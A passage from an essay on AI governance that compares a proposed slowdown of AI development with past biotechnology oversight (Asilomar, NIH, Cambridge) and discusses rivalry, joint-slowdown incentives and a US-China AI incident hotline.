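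AI development is also much faster. The Cambridge board took more than four months over one laboratory, and the NIH took 16 months after Asilomar to issue full guidelines. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is right, a panel as slow as Cambridge's would take a third to two-thirds of the available time. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. A standing committee could respond faster, as the NIH's did once it was revising its rules every three months. Amodei argues that slower development would give the public more time to deliberate.

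Rivalry is the hardest difference to deal with. The biologists depended on one another's good opinion and on money from a few funders, so anyone who broke the pause risked losing both. AI companies compete for customers, and the United States and China compete for power. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that slowing down only works if each side believes the other will too.

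Suppose a company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10%. It expects that stopping alone would lower this only to 9%, because its rivals would carry on, but that a joint slowdown would lower it to 3%. That company could honestly warn of a 10% danger and ask for a joint slowdown while it keeps building. So continued development doesn't prove that a warning is insincere, though critics often assume it does. But a company that never wanted to stop can use the same reasoning as an excuse.

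Governments can change that calculation by making agreements that each side can check. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. The hotline could help each government tell an accident from an attack, but the public will learn about those incidents only if one of the governments discloses them.
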